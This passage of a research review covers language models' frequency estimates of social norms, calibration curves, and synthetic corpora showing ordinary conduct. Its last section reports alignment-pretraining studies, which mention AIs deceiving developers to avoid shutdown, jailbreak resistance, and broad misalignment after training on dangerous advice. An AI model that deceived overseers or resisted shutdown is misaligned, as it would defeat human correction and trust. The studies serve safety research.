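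Qi and colleagues' results are less encouraging but harder to interpret. They had five models divide up the day for simulated versions of their ATUS respondents, then estimated how characteristics such as race and marriage affected the time given to each activity. Married respondents spent less of their day on leisure, work and sleep than single respondents, and more on other things, but most of the models understated this difference. Giving GPT-4o research papers on the subject raised its similarity to the human pattern from 0.28 to 0.74, on a scale from −1 to 1, but doing the same with DeepSeek-V3 lowered its similarity from 0.70 to −0.02.

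The prompt may explain part of this. The version printed in the paper gives the person's gender, age, race, education and income, but not marital status. It also includes an instruction to maximize happiness, so the model may describe an ideal day instead of a typical one.

The percentage for each behavior can be correct even when the combinations of behaviors are wrong. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, checked whether each real respondent's full set of answers resembled that of some simulated respondent. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer independently from the real percentages. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey and found that simulated people's beliefs fit together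 more neatly than real people's do. Reweighting has a similar weakness, because matching the shares of people who exercise and who smoke does not ensure that the right number do both.

Simulated answers are more useful when combined with some real answers to the same question. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), estimates from simulated answers alone had a bias of 24% to 86%. Using some of the human answers to measure and remove the error brought the bias below 5%, and the simulated answers raised the effective sample size modestly, by up to 14%.

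## Calibrating a model's frequency estimates

Developers calibrate a trained model by comparing its estimates for some events with those events' known frequencies, working out how the estimates tend to be wrong, and correcting its estimates for other events accordingly.

### Which number to correct

A language model can produce several numbers for the same event, and most of them are not estimates of how often it happens. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time. If the model continues a story about a toss, the probability it gives "heads" reflects how people write about coins. If a user asks it to predict the toss, "heads" is always the best guess, so the probability of that answer should be close to 100%. The model should answer 60% only if the user asks for the chance of heads.

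Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state the frequency. The stated figure is at least an estimate of how often something happens, but it is not a real-world frequency either, since the model learned about the world from text. They acknowledge that such figures are often poorly calibrated.

The probability a model gives a sentence also depends heavily on its wording. *Event knowledge in large language models* compared sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer." The correlation between a model's scores for the two versions ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, depending on the model, while the correlation for people's plausibility ratings was 0.90. A formula that converted sentence scores into frequencies would therefore often give the same event two different frequencies.

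It is also better to ask a model for numbers than words. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models interpret expressions like "unlikely" as higher probabilities than people do, and asking the models to explain their answers doesn't correct this.

### Fitting a curve to known frequencies

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose anchors, which are events with known frequencies. They should resemble the events of interest and range from rare to common.
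2. Ask the model how often each one happens, using the same wording every time.
3. Fit a curve that converts the model's estimates into the known frequencies.
4. Test the curve on other events with known frequencies.
5. If it passes, apply it to events whose frequencies nobody has measured.

A simple choice is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which suits frequencies that range from a handful to millions:

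log(corrected estimate) = a + b × log(original estimate)

Here a moves all the estimates up or down, and b spreads them out if it is above 1. For shares, such as the share of arrivals that are punctual, the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), work better because they keep the result between 0% and 100%. Isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, is more flexible but needs more anchors.

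The following example uses real figures, but from people instead of a language model. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 39 people, recruited through a campus newspaper, to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. The researchers told participants that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000. Fitting the line to seven of the causes, with base-10 logarithms, gives a = −3.481 and b = 2.132.

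| Cause of death | Used for | Official figure | People's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | Fitting | 17 | 202 | 27 |
| Tornado | Fitting | 90 | 688 | 370 |
| Appendicitis | Fitting | 902 | 880 | 630 |
| Tuberculosis | Fitting | 3,690 | 966 | 760 |
| Drowning | Fitting | 7,380 | 1,989 | 3,600 |
| Suicide | Fitting | 24,600 | 6,675 | 47,000 |
| Heart disease | Fitting | 738,000 | 25,900 | 850,000 |
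| Flood | Testing | 205 | 863 | 600 |
| Asthma | Testing | 1,886 | 769 | 470 |
| Homicide | Testing | 18,860 | 8,441 | 78,000 |
| Stroke | Testing | 209,100 | 10,668 | 130,000 |

The correction helps overall. The estimate for stroke was about 20 times too low and is now 1.6 times too low. Across 29 causes left out of the fitting, the median error falls from a factor of 4.8 to 2.9. (This excludes smallpox, which killed nobody, and totals such as "all cancer.") But the homicide estimate gets worse, going from about half the official figure to four times it. The curve raises high estimates because people underestimate most common causes of death, but they underestimated homicide much less than the others.

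### Errors of order

People thought that floods killed more Americans than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. The corrected estimates still rank floods above asthma. No rising calibration curve can fix this, because it always gives the higher estimate a higher corrected value.

Language models often rank events in the wrong order of plausibility. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested whether five models, released between 2018 and 2023, gave the more plausible of two sentences a higher probability. They did so about 96% of the time when the alternative was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher," but only about 78% of the time when it was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny." People's ratings were right for 100% and 95% of the same pairs, respectively. So even a perfect calibration curve would leave about a fifth of the pairs of likely and unlikely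 events in the wrong order.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that models can fail on impossible events too. They tested 35 models on pairs such as an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, which is odd but possible, and a brake giving it one, which is impossible but related to cars. No model did better than chance, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

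Both studies used sentence probabilities from models without post-training. If asked, a current chatbot would be very unlikely to say that brakes issue parking tickets, which is another reason to calibrate stated estimates instead of sentence probabilities.

Stated estimates have errors of order as well. In Eriksson and colleagues' comparison of 90 societies, all four models rated behavior as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Developers could fix that by adding a constant. The models also understated the differences between societies, and it is tempting to fix that by stretching them. But this would make the estimates worse. If the estimates have a correlation of r with the real ratings, and a correction gives them the right average and spread, then

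average squared error = 2 × (1 − r) × real variance between societies

Giving every society the same average rating would produce a mean squared error equal to the real variance between societies, so stretching the models' estimates does better only if r is above 0.5. For these models, r averaged 0.33 at best, so stretching would mostly magnify differences they had got wrong.

Changing the order requires more information about each event. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that two things helped predict which causes of death people overestimated most, compared with other causes of similar frequency. One was how often a local newspaper reported deaths from the cause, and the other was how many people it tends to kill at once. A correction could include a rating of how newsworthy each event is:

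log(corrected estimate) = a + b × log(original estimate) − c × newsworthiness

With a large enough c, floods would drop below asthma. The model could perhaps supply the ratings itself. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), larger models and those that reason step by step rated common properties as clearly unremarkable, while models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated most properties as mildly striking, however common they were. No one seems to have tried this correction on a language model's estimates.

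### How much the estimates are worth

An early attempt to correct frequency estimates used no anchors. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT on time expressions from news, where durations in years were about ten times as common as durations in seconds. They adjusted the weights in training so that the model would not favor a unit just because journalists use it often. Their full method reduced the average error for durations from 1.33 units to 0.75, where one unit is a step such as from days to weeks. Without the adjustment, the error was 0.84. For frequencies, the adjustment made almost no difference (1.17 compared with 1.20).

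These results may make the adjustment look better than it is, because the researchers selected test events spread roughly evenly across the units, whereas real events that last seconds must vastly outnumber those that last decades. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the news archive's distortion, but they had no measurements of how common short and long events are.

More recent models still give rather weak estimates. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked six leading models to estimate real-world quantities and say how uncertain they were. The estimates were worth about as much as five observations from the real data. If that held for punctuality, developers could treat the model's estimate as five extra survey answers. Suppose the model says that 60% of arrivals are punctual and a survey of 45 people says 90%. The combined estimate would be

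(5 × 60% + 45 × 90%) / 50 = 87%

So a model's estimate is most useful where nobody can run even a small survey, but such cases also tend to lack good anchors.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' estimates for demographic groups with survey results. In 134 of 164 tests, the estimates partly reflected how the groups differ. But only seven tests showed them to be more accurate than a baseline that gave every group the survey's average answer. Calibration could still help, because a curve can correct the level of the estimates if the models have the differences roughly right. Calibrated estimates should be used only if they are more accurate than that baseline.

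### When the anchors are people's guesses

Few everyday behaviors have official statistics, but using annotators' estimates as anchors instead is risky, as Lichtenstein and colleagues' results on causes of death show. Some of the errors were simple enough for a curve to largely correct. People overestimated most causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated most of the more common ones.

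Other errors in people's estimates looked much like reporting bias. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the local newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often, and people judged it to be more common. In the 184 days of coverage that the researchers checked, the newspaper reported no deaths from diabetes. People estimated that diabetes killed about 2,100 Americans a year, but the real figure was almost 39,000. A model calibrated to such estimates would learn the same bias.

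Hiring more annotators would not solve this, because people tend to make the same mistakes. A second group in the study started from a different example, 1,000 deaths a year from electrocution. The two groups overestimated and underestimated mostly the same causes, and their errors had a correlation of 0.91 after adjustment for each group's curve. The second group gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so even an example in the instructions can shift the answers.

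Warning people about the bias did not help either. The researchers showed a new group some badly misjudged pairs of causes, along with the earlier answers, and explained how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. On average, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth than the old ones, compared with 52.4% in a group that received no explanation.

A model's estimates may sometimes be more accurate than the annotators'. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people put the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot at about 78%, on average. GPT-4o's estimate was 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 93%. Since women are a small minority of pilots, the models' estimates were probably closer to the true probability, and calibrating them to people's answers would have made them less accurate.

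Models' estimates of how people enforce norms have the same problem. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how others would react to someone breaking a norm, for example by taking credit for a coworker's work. Doing nothing made up 60% of the reactions they expected from strangers but only 22% of those from family and close friends. Six models predicted more gossip and confrontation than the participants did. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since a confrontation makes a better story than a stranger walking past. Calibrating the models to these answers would probably make them more realistic, but the study measured only people's expectations, not what bystanders actually do.

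### When people misjudge each other

People's beliefs about a norm can be wrong in either direction. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) cites research showing that college students overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking. But people underestimate others' willingness to fight climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a global survey in which 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, while people thought only 43% would. It also cites studies showing that people underestimate how many others already act to limit climate change.

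Models can learn these misperceptions. Powdthavee and Geiger gave four models facts about each of 125 countries, including how willing its people were to contribute, and asked what share of the population people there would think was willing. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, about the same as a regression fitted to the survey data. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 14.8 points. So a model may be able to estimate both the real share and the share people imagine well, and a vague question could produce either estimate.

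A calibrated model should report that 69% of people say they would contribute, and give the 43% only as what people believe about others. The 69% is what people told an interviewer, though, and fewer might actually pay. For an everyday norm such as punctuality, if records show that 90% of staff arrive on time but staff guess 70%, the model should report 90%. Developers would therefore need separate anchors for what people do, what they believe others do, and what they approve of.

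The belief still helps predict what someone will do. People are more willing to contribute when they think others are contributing, so a model predicting how a new employee will behave may need the 70% as well as the 90%.

Telling people the true figure can also change what they do. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* describes rapid changes in behavior after people learn what others really think. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence mixed, at least for climate action, and say corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large. A developer who made the model exaggerate compliance to encourage it would be over-correcting, and users who noticed would have good reason to distrust its other estimates.

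## Generating text that shows ordinary norm-following

Reweighting cannot supply events that text never mentions, and collecting new descriptions from people is slow. Developers can instead have a language model write the missing training text to a specification, producing a synthetic corpus. They might request thousands of scenes in which people turn up on time, wait their turn and return what they borrow. The main danger is that the model learned from text with the same bias, so it may leave out the same things, as GPT-4 did when it wrote captions.

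The closest precedents are collections of dialogues about social norms. Their methods are useful, but researchers built most of these collections to train models to detect violations, so they contain far more bad behavior than a corpus of ordinary conduct should.

### NormDial

Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *NORMDIAL*, had ChatGPT write 4,231 two-person dialogues in Chinese and English in which someone follows or breaks a norm. They started from a list by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers. Its experts had described five Chinese norms for each of ten kinds of exchange, such as apologies, requests and compliments. The rest took five stages:

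1. ChatGPT proposed more Chinese norms, then adapted them to American culture. People with at least ten years' experience of each culture corrected or removed the bad ones, which left 133 Chinese and 134 American norms.
2. For each norm, ChatGPT listed ten short scenarios, each with a place and a relationship, such as two customers in a café.
3. It expanded each scenario into a situation with names and details.
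4. It wrote a dialogue for each situation.
5. It labeled every turn as following the norm, violating it or irrelevant to it.

The second and third stages produced more varied wording than having ChatGPT write dialogues directly from the norms. They also introduced errors. Annotators found that the situation matched its norm in 98% to 100% of the Chinese cases they checked, 90% of the American cases of compliance, and only 74% of the American violations.

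Annotators then rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 alongside others.

| Dialogues | Natural | Interesting |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, NormDial | 3.78 | 3.66 |
| Chinese, transcripts of online videos | 3.69 | 2.53 |
| Chinese, written by people for the study | 4.50 | 4.25 |
| English, NormDial | 4.41 | 4.22 |
| English, DailyDialog (from material for English learners) | 4.39 | 4.34 |
| English, written by people for the study | 4.15 | 3.95 |

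On the second scale, 1 means "generic and dull." The transcripts scored lowest. They are probably the closest of the six to real conversation, though some come from TV shows. A developer who kept only the interesting dialogues would discard the ordinary ones, which are the reason for making the corpus.

ChatGPT's labels were less reliable than its dialogues. People corrected the labels for 200 dialogues in each language and found that ChatGPT had identified 86% of the real violations in Chinese and 99% in English. But only 54% of the turns it labeled as violations in Chinese, and 51% in English, were real violations. It therefore counted 1.6 times the actual number of violations in Chinese and 1.9 times in English, often because it also labeled the turns leading up to a violation as violations. It overcounted compliance by only 8% in Chinese and 16% in English.

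NormDial's main weakness for teaching ordinary conduct is that each dialogue is about its norm, although people who are following a norm rarely talk about it. Annotators checked that the norm was the main topic. When Li and colleagues used software to sort the situations into 30 topics, "norm" was among the top ten words for seven of the topics.

### Corpora full of violations

Later collections moved even further from ordinary conduct. The table shows how often violations occur in three of them.

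| Corpus | Dialogues | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| RENOVI, written by people | 512 | 14% of utterances |
| RENOVI, written by ChatGPT | 8,746 | 28% of utterances |
| NormHint | 1,743 | 24% of utterances |
| NormGenesis | 10,800 | Two-thirds of dialogues |

*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on Chinese norms and on how people can repair a violation. People and ChatGPT wrote dialogues from similar outlines, each giving a place, a relationship, a topic and some norms. ChatGPT's dialogues had twice as many violations per utterance, though the instructions may explain part of the difference. Its dialogues were also more alike, and a larger share of them concerned criticism. Reviewers did not agree on the labels for 37% of the ChatGPT dialogues they checked, compared with 19% of the human ones.

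RENOVI also tests such text as training data. The researchers trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa to identify which kind of norm an utterance involves, and tested it on human dialogues. Its score, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 51.8 after training on about 300 human dialogues and 39.6 after training on all 8,746 synthetic ones. Training on both raised the score to 60.6, so the synthetic text was a good supplement to human text, though a poor substitute for it.

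*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu and Goldwasser, 2026), a revision of a 2024 paper, presents NormHint. Wu and Goldwasser reversed NormDial's order because starting from a norm can make a dialogue contrived. Their model first generated two characters, their relationship and a plausible situation, then wrote the conversation, and finally checked it for broken norms. Annotators judged 96% of a sample of situations likely and rated the dialogues' naturalness 4.11 out of 5 on average.

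The situations were all conflicts, however, and the instructions told the model how to escalate them. Wu and Goldwasser explain that this counters the model's "overly optimistic defaults." Each dialogue also has a second version, in which the model rewrites the first offending line and continues without being told to escalate. These versions are calmer but still start with a quarrel developing. A corpus of ordinary conduct could keep the reversed order and leave out the conflict.

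Training a small Llama model on NormHint only slightly improved its accuracy at spotting norm violations in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, from 16.3% to 17.5%, or about 13 more of the 1,096 cases. Training on NormDial lowered it to 15.1%. Every test case was a presumed violation, so a model that labeled every case a violation would have scored very well.

*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) reports the most relevant training test, because the test used only dialogues in which people follow norms. The full corpus covers English, Chinese and Korean, with equal numbers of dialogues that show compliance, a violation, and a violation followed by repair. The researchers trained four models on the compliance dialogues and had them continue everyday conversations. An automatic judge preferred their replies to those of models trained on NormDial 51% to 79% of the time. Chinese speakers preferred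 replies produced after training on NormGenesis 77% of the time, those produced after training on NormDial 18%, and those from the untrained model 5%.

These results show that training on compliance can make replies more appropriate. None of the tests measured whether the models' estimates of how often people follow norms became more accurate.

A model could also learn a new error from the repair dialogues. Of the English ones, 99% include an apology and 83% include an offer to make up for the offense, which are surely higher rates than in real life.

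### Why a queue needs a queue-jumper

*Beyond Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the common assumption that stories need a conflict to be interesting. A model that has learned this assumption from its training text may, when asked for a scene about a queue, write about someone who jumps it. If told not to, it may have the customers remark on the importance of waiting their turn, which people in a real queue already know.

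Studies of generated stories suggest that models tend to write about trouble, but mild trouble that ends well. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared plot summaries by GPT-4 with summaries of real films. In more than half of GPT-4's plots, the hero falls into a crisis and gets out of it. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's.

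In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot, in which someone in a small town, often just back from the city, solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. The study used one small model and one prompt, but *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which the same names, places and jobs recurred across five systems. Using several models to write a corpus may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

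Newer models have similar tendencies. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) derived a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered the same questions about every story.

| Share of stories in which | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
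| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The resolution lies in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

In stories about norms, these habits would produce a breach, an apology and a lesson. A model trained on such stories could overestimate how often people break norms and how often they reconcile. Making the stories more like human fiction would not solve this, because published fiction doesn't represent ordinary life accurately either. Polishing the prose would not be enough. When Russell and colleagues had a model rewrite clichés and overwrought passages in generated stories, a classifier using only narrative choices could still identify almost all of the stories as machine-generated. The plan for each scene therefore has to change before the model writes it.

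### Making the corpus

The table lists the steps, the main options at each and a sign that something has gone wrong.

| Step | Options | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the norms | Experts, surveys, annotators, checklists from video | The list contains only rules that people argue about |
| List settings and roles | Time-use categories, existing collections such as NormBank, a model's suggestions | The same offices and cafés keep appearing |
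| Set the shares of compliance, minor lapses and violations | Records, surveys, an openly stated assumption | Each gets a third because that was convenient |
| Prompt for text | Stories, messages, minutes, diaries, instructions | Characters recite the rule |
| Filter | Plausibility scores, searches for unwanted phrases | The dullest scenes disappear |
| Remove near-duplicates | A similarity limit, or one example from each cluster | The share of compliance falls |
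| Have people check a sample | Members of the group in question | Checkers often disagree, or most scenes need correcting |
| Mix with ordinary text | Different proportions and stages of training | The model improves only on text that resembles the corpus |

The source of the norms limits which norms the generated text can show. For example, NormDial adapted its American norms from its Chinese ones, so a norm with no Chinese counterpart was unlikely to be included. NormGenesis drew its Korean norms partly from answers to the World Values Survey, which covers what people value but omits rules too obvious to ask about.

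The best evidence on varying the settings comes from CommonSyn, a collection of 83,184 generated sentences about everyday scenes, though it concerns common-sense facts rather than norms. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026) describes the task, which is to write a plausible sentence from a few given concepts, such as "bicycle," "ride" and "street." When asked to invent 20,000 sets of concepts, a model used only 805 different concepts. When given two random concepts from a human-written set and asked to add one to three more, it used 4,260, more than the 3,677 in the human-written sets. A developer could similarly give the model a random setting and role for each scene instead of letting it choose.

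A random number generator should also decide who complies, because models are bad at following percentages. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, and they answered "0" almost every time. A model that is told 90% of people are punctual and asked for one scene at a time might therefore over-correct and make everybody punctual. Asking for many scenes in one response brings the average closer to the target but makes the batches too similar to one another. When asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of "1," most models gave exactly one "1" in most batches.

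The problem also affects descriptive text. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had models write 1,000 descriptions of people for an image generator, with target shares of sex and ethnicity taken from the US census. The models systematically missed the targets. An ordinary program can instead sample what should happen in each scene and pass the result to the model.

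Choosing a prompting method involves a trade-off between quality and variety. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on sentences written in three ways and had GPT-4o compare the model's output with human-written sentences.

| How the generator wrote the training sentences | Trained model wins or ties | Variety of its output |
|---|---|---|
| One per request, with changing examples | 53.1% | 24.6 |
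| Several in one response | 44.6% | 36.3 |
| One at a time, after explaining how the concepts relate | 43.4% | 32.0 |
| CommonSyn, a selection from all three | 47.3% | 34.2 |

The same model won or tied only 31.7% of the time after training on an existing collection of human sentences, many of them repetitive or incomplete. Giving the generator a different persona for each request added variety but reduced plausibility, because the trained model started to role-play. For norms, a role such as "nurse on a night shift" is probably safer than a full character sketch.

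CommonSyn's filtering would need changes. A model scored each sentence for plausibility from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those below 4. They then favored sentences that differed most from the others, measured as

distinctiveness = 1 − average similarity to the other sentences

Favoring unusual examples suits a collection meant to be varied. In a corpus of ordinary conduct, however, it would bring back reporting bias, for example by selecting a colleague who arrives by canoe over one who takes the bus. The places, jobs and topics should vary, but the conduct should stay ordinary.

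Removing near-duplicates can also lower the share of scenes that show norm-following. Wu and Goldwasser grouped similar situations and kept one from each group. Suppose a corpus has 900 punctual scenes and 100 late ones, and this step removes half of the punctual scenes but only a tenth of the late ones because the punctual scenes are more alike. That leaves 450 and 90, so the punctual share falls from 90% to 83%. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates within each category and then writing replacements.

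The last step, mixing, is hard because the synthetic scenes must offset the bias in existing text. In an earlier example, 6% of the arrivals described in existing text were punctual. If the synthetic scenes have the correct rate of 90%, a mix with equal numbers of arrivals from each source reaches only 48%. To reach 80%, the synthetic scenes would have to supply 88% of all arrivals. Making every synthetic arrival punctual would raise the rate faster, but the synthetic corpus would then overstate how often people are punctual.

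The mix also may not work as intended if the model can tell the two sources apart. A classifier given the full text of Russell and colleagues' stories separated human from generated ones almost perfectly. A language model in training could presumably pick up the same differences and learn that people are punctual in text that resembles the synthetic corpus but late in other text. To check for this, developers should test the trained model on prompts written by people in styles that the corpus doesn't use.

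### A specification for punctuality

Suppose developers want to generate 10,000 descriptions of people arriving at work meetings. The shares below are assumptions, which developers should replace with figures from comparable workplaces' records if they can.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| On time or early | 9,000 arrivals (90%) |
| Up to ten minutes late | 700 (7%) |
| Later than that, or absent | 300 (3%) |
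| Settings | Drawn at random from a list of workplaces, including farms, hospitals and warehouses |
| Forms | Minutes, messages, diary entries, shift notes, stories |
| Comments on punctuality | In at most 2% of punctual arrivals |
| Reactions to lateness | Mostly brief or none |

The program should draw a separate outcome for each person at a meeting. If each of five people independently has a 90% chance of being on time, all five will be on time at only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of meetings. A corpus in which 90% of meetings start with everyone present would overstate how punctual individuals are. In reality, a snowstorm can delay everybody, so a more realistic program would sometimes make several people late together.

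The scenes still need a subject, and the simplest solution is to give them a problem unrelated to the norm. To show punctuality as a background detail, a prompt could ask for the minutes of an 8:30 meeting at a garden center about a delivery of frost-damaged plants, with all five staff there at the start. The prompt should also forbid comments on timekeeping. "Maria arrived at 8:30 sharp, knowing that punctuality shows respect" would break this rule, while "At 8:30 Maria passed round the photos of the damage" would be fine.

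The second sentence can teach a model that people are usually on time without saying so. If text about an 8:30 meeting usually goes on to show everyone present, the model should learn to expect that. It is less certain that the model would also give a better answer when asked how often people are late, so the corpus should include some meeting minutes and shift notes that list who was there and when.

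After generation, the developers need to count the arrivals, since the model may have ignored its instructions or added a latecomer to make a scene more interesting. Another model's raw count can be misleading. With the error rates that ChatGPT had on NormDial's English dialogues, a corpus with exactly 1,000 late or absent people would appear to have about 1,930. The overcount would probably be worse in practice, because false alarms make up a larger share of the total when real violations are rare. Developers who trusted the count would add scenes of people arriving on time that the corpus didn't need.

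A current model should label more accurately, but its errors still need measuring. People can check a random sample of arrivals to find how often the labeler catches real lateness and how often it raises a false alarm. The corrected share is then

late share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the labeler correctly flags 95% of late or absent people and wrongly flags 5% of punctual ones. If it flags 14% of all arrivals, the corrected share of late or absent people is (14% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), or 10%, which matches the specification. The checkers can also estimate this share directly from a random sample. With 500 arrivals, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% punctuality from 80%, but not from 91%.

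## What training on stories of good conduct does to a model

Experiments with text about AI systems, rather than people, provide the strongest evidence on whether training on a corpus of ordinary conduct changes a model. Most of the text in these experiments depicts high-stakes choices, such as whether an AI should deceive its developers to avoid being shut down, and very little depicts anything as routine as waiting in line.

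The experiments are still relevant because text about AI also seems to have a reporting bias. Screenwriters invent computers that turn on their crews, and safety researchers describe how an AI might deceive people, but hardly anyone writes about an AI that schedules a meeting correctly. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that AIs misbehave, and then misbehave itself when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' intentions.

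A model's expectations about how AIs behave can affect its conduct directly, because it plays the part of the AI. Its expectations about how people behave have a less direct effect. A model that learns that people usually arrive on time has a more accurate picture of people, but it may not become more reliable itself.

### Training from scratch on well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most documents about AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, which were about AIs behaving badly in one version and behaving well in the other. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

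The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. Other models wrote synthetic documents to match the article questions, including an average of about 2,800 per question in which an AI behaves well. The researchers generated none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

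| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model chose between the two actions at close to the 50% rate expected from guessing. Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that such text pushes models toward misaligned answers. Adding good examples helped far more. Filtering can stop a model from learning that AIs deceive people, but it doesn't show the model what an AI should do instead.

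The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the effect extended beyond the scenarios in the documents. It may not have extended very far, since both sets of questions cover similar risks in the same two-option format. The right answers are also obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be a good assistant, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure whether a model will pick the action a well-behaved AI would take. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a long task with real tools would be a more realistic test, but their models were too weak for that.

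Some of the improvement remained after post-training. When instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But OLMo 2, a more capable open model of similar size, chose it only 8% of the time under the same instruction, without training on any of these documents. Better conventional training may therefore achieve much the same result on this test.

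The effect also persisted when the researchers trained the finished models further on harmless material, mostly multiple-choice questions and Python code. But when they trained the models on subtly dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and the one trained on good examples was no more resistant than the others.

### Adding the documents early or late

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so it matters whether developers can train an existing model on good examples instead. Tice and colleagues tried adding the examples throughout training, only during midtraining, or only in a final stage of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the article questions.

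| When the researchers added the documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction to be a good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Before post-training, the models did better the later they saw the documents. After post-training, adding the documents throughout was best, but adding them in the final stage came close with less than a tenth of the synthetic text. Because the researchers trained only one model for each condition, some of these differences could be chance.

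*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger advantage for starting early. The researchers kept the original text of existing documents and inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of them. In each reflection, a synthetic character comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written statement of the values it should hold. About half the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. They then trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, adding the reflections either from the start or only during midtraining, and gave all the models the same post-training.

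Adding the reflections from the start led the models to follow the constitution more closely and choose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding them only during midtraining was enough to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, but did not improve their choices in those dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the advantage of adding the reflections early was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character in the reflections.

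Early training may matter more for general values than for questions that closely match the documents, which would explain why the two studies differ. The studies also used very different material. Tice and colleagues changed how AIs behave in the text, while Minder and colleagues kept everyone's behavior the same and added judgments about it. Applied to human norms, the second method could teach a model what people approve of without correcting its estimates of what they do. For example, adding a sensible comment on punctuality to every story about a late colleague would not change how often colleagues are late in the text.

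Adding documents modestly reduced the model's capability. In Tice and colleagues' study, the average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when they added documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. The largest drops with early documents were 11 points each, on easy science questions and on common-sense questions about physical objects. The second drop is worrying for a method meant to teach everyday expectations, although chance may have contributed here too.

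### Stories that did not help

The documents that worked for Tice and colleagues read like short articles, film summaries and news reports. They describe an AI in a situation like one in the test and explain why it chose the good action over the bad one.

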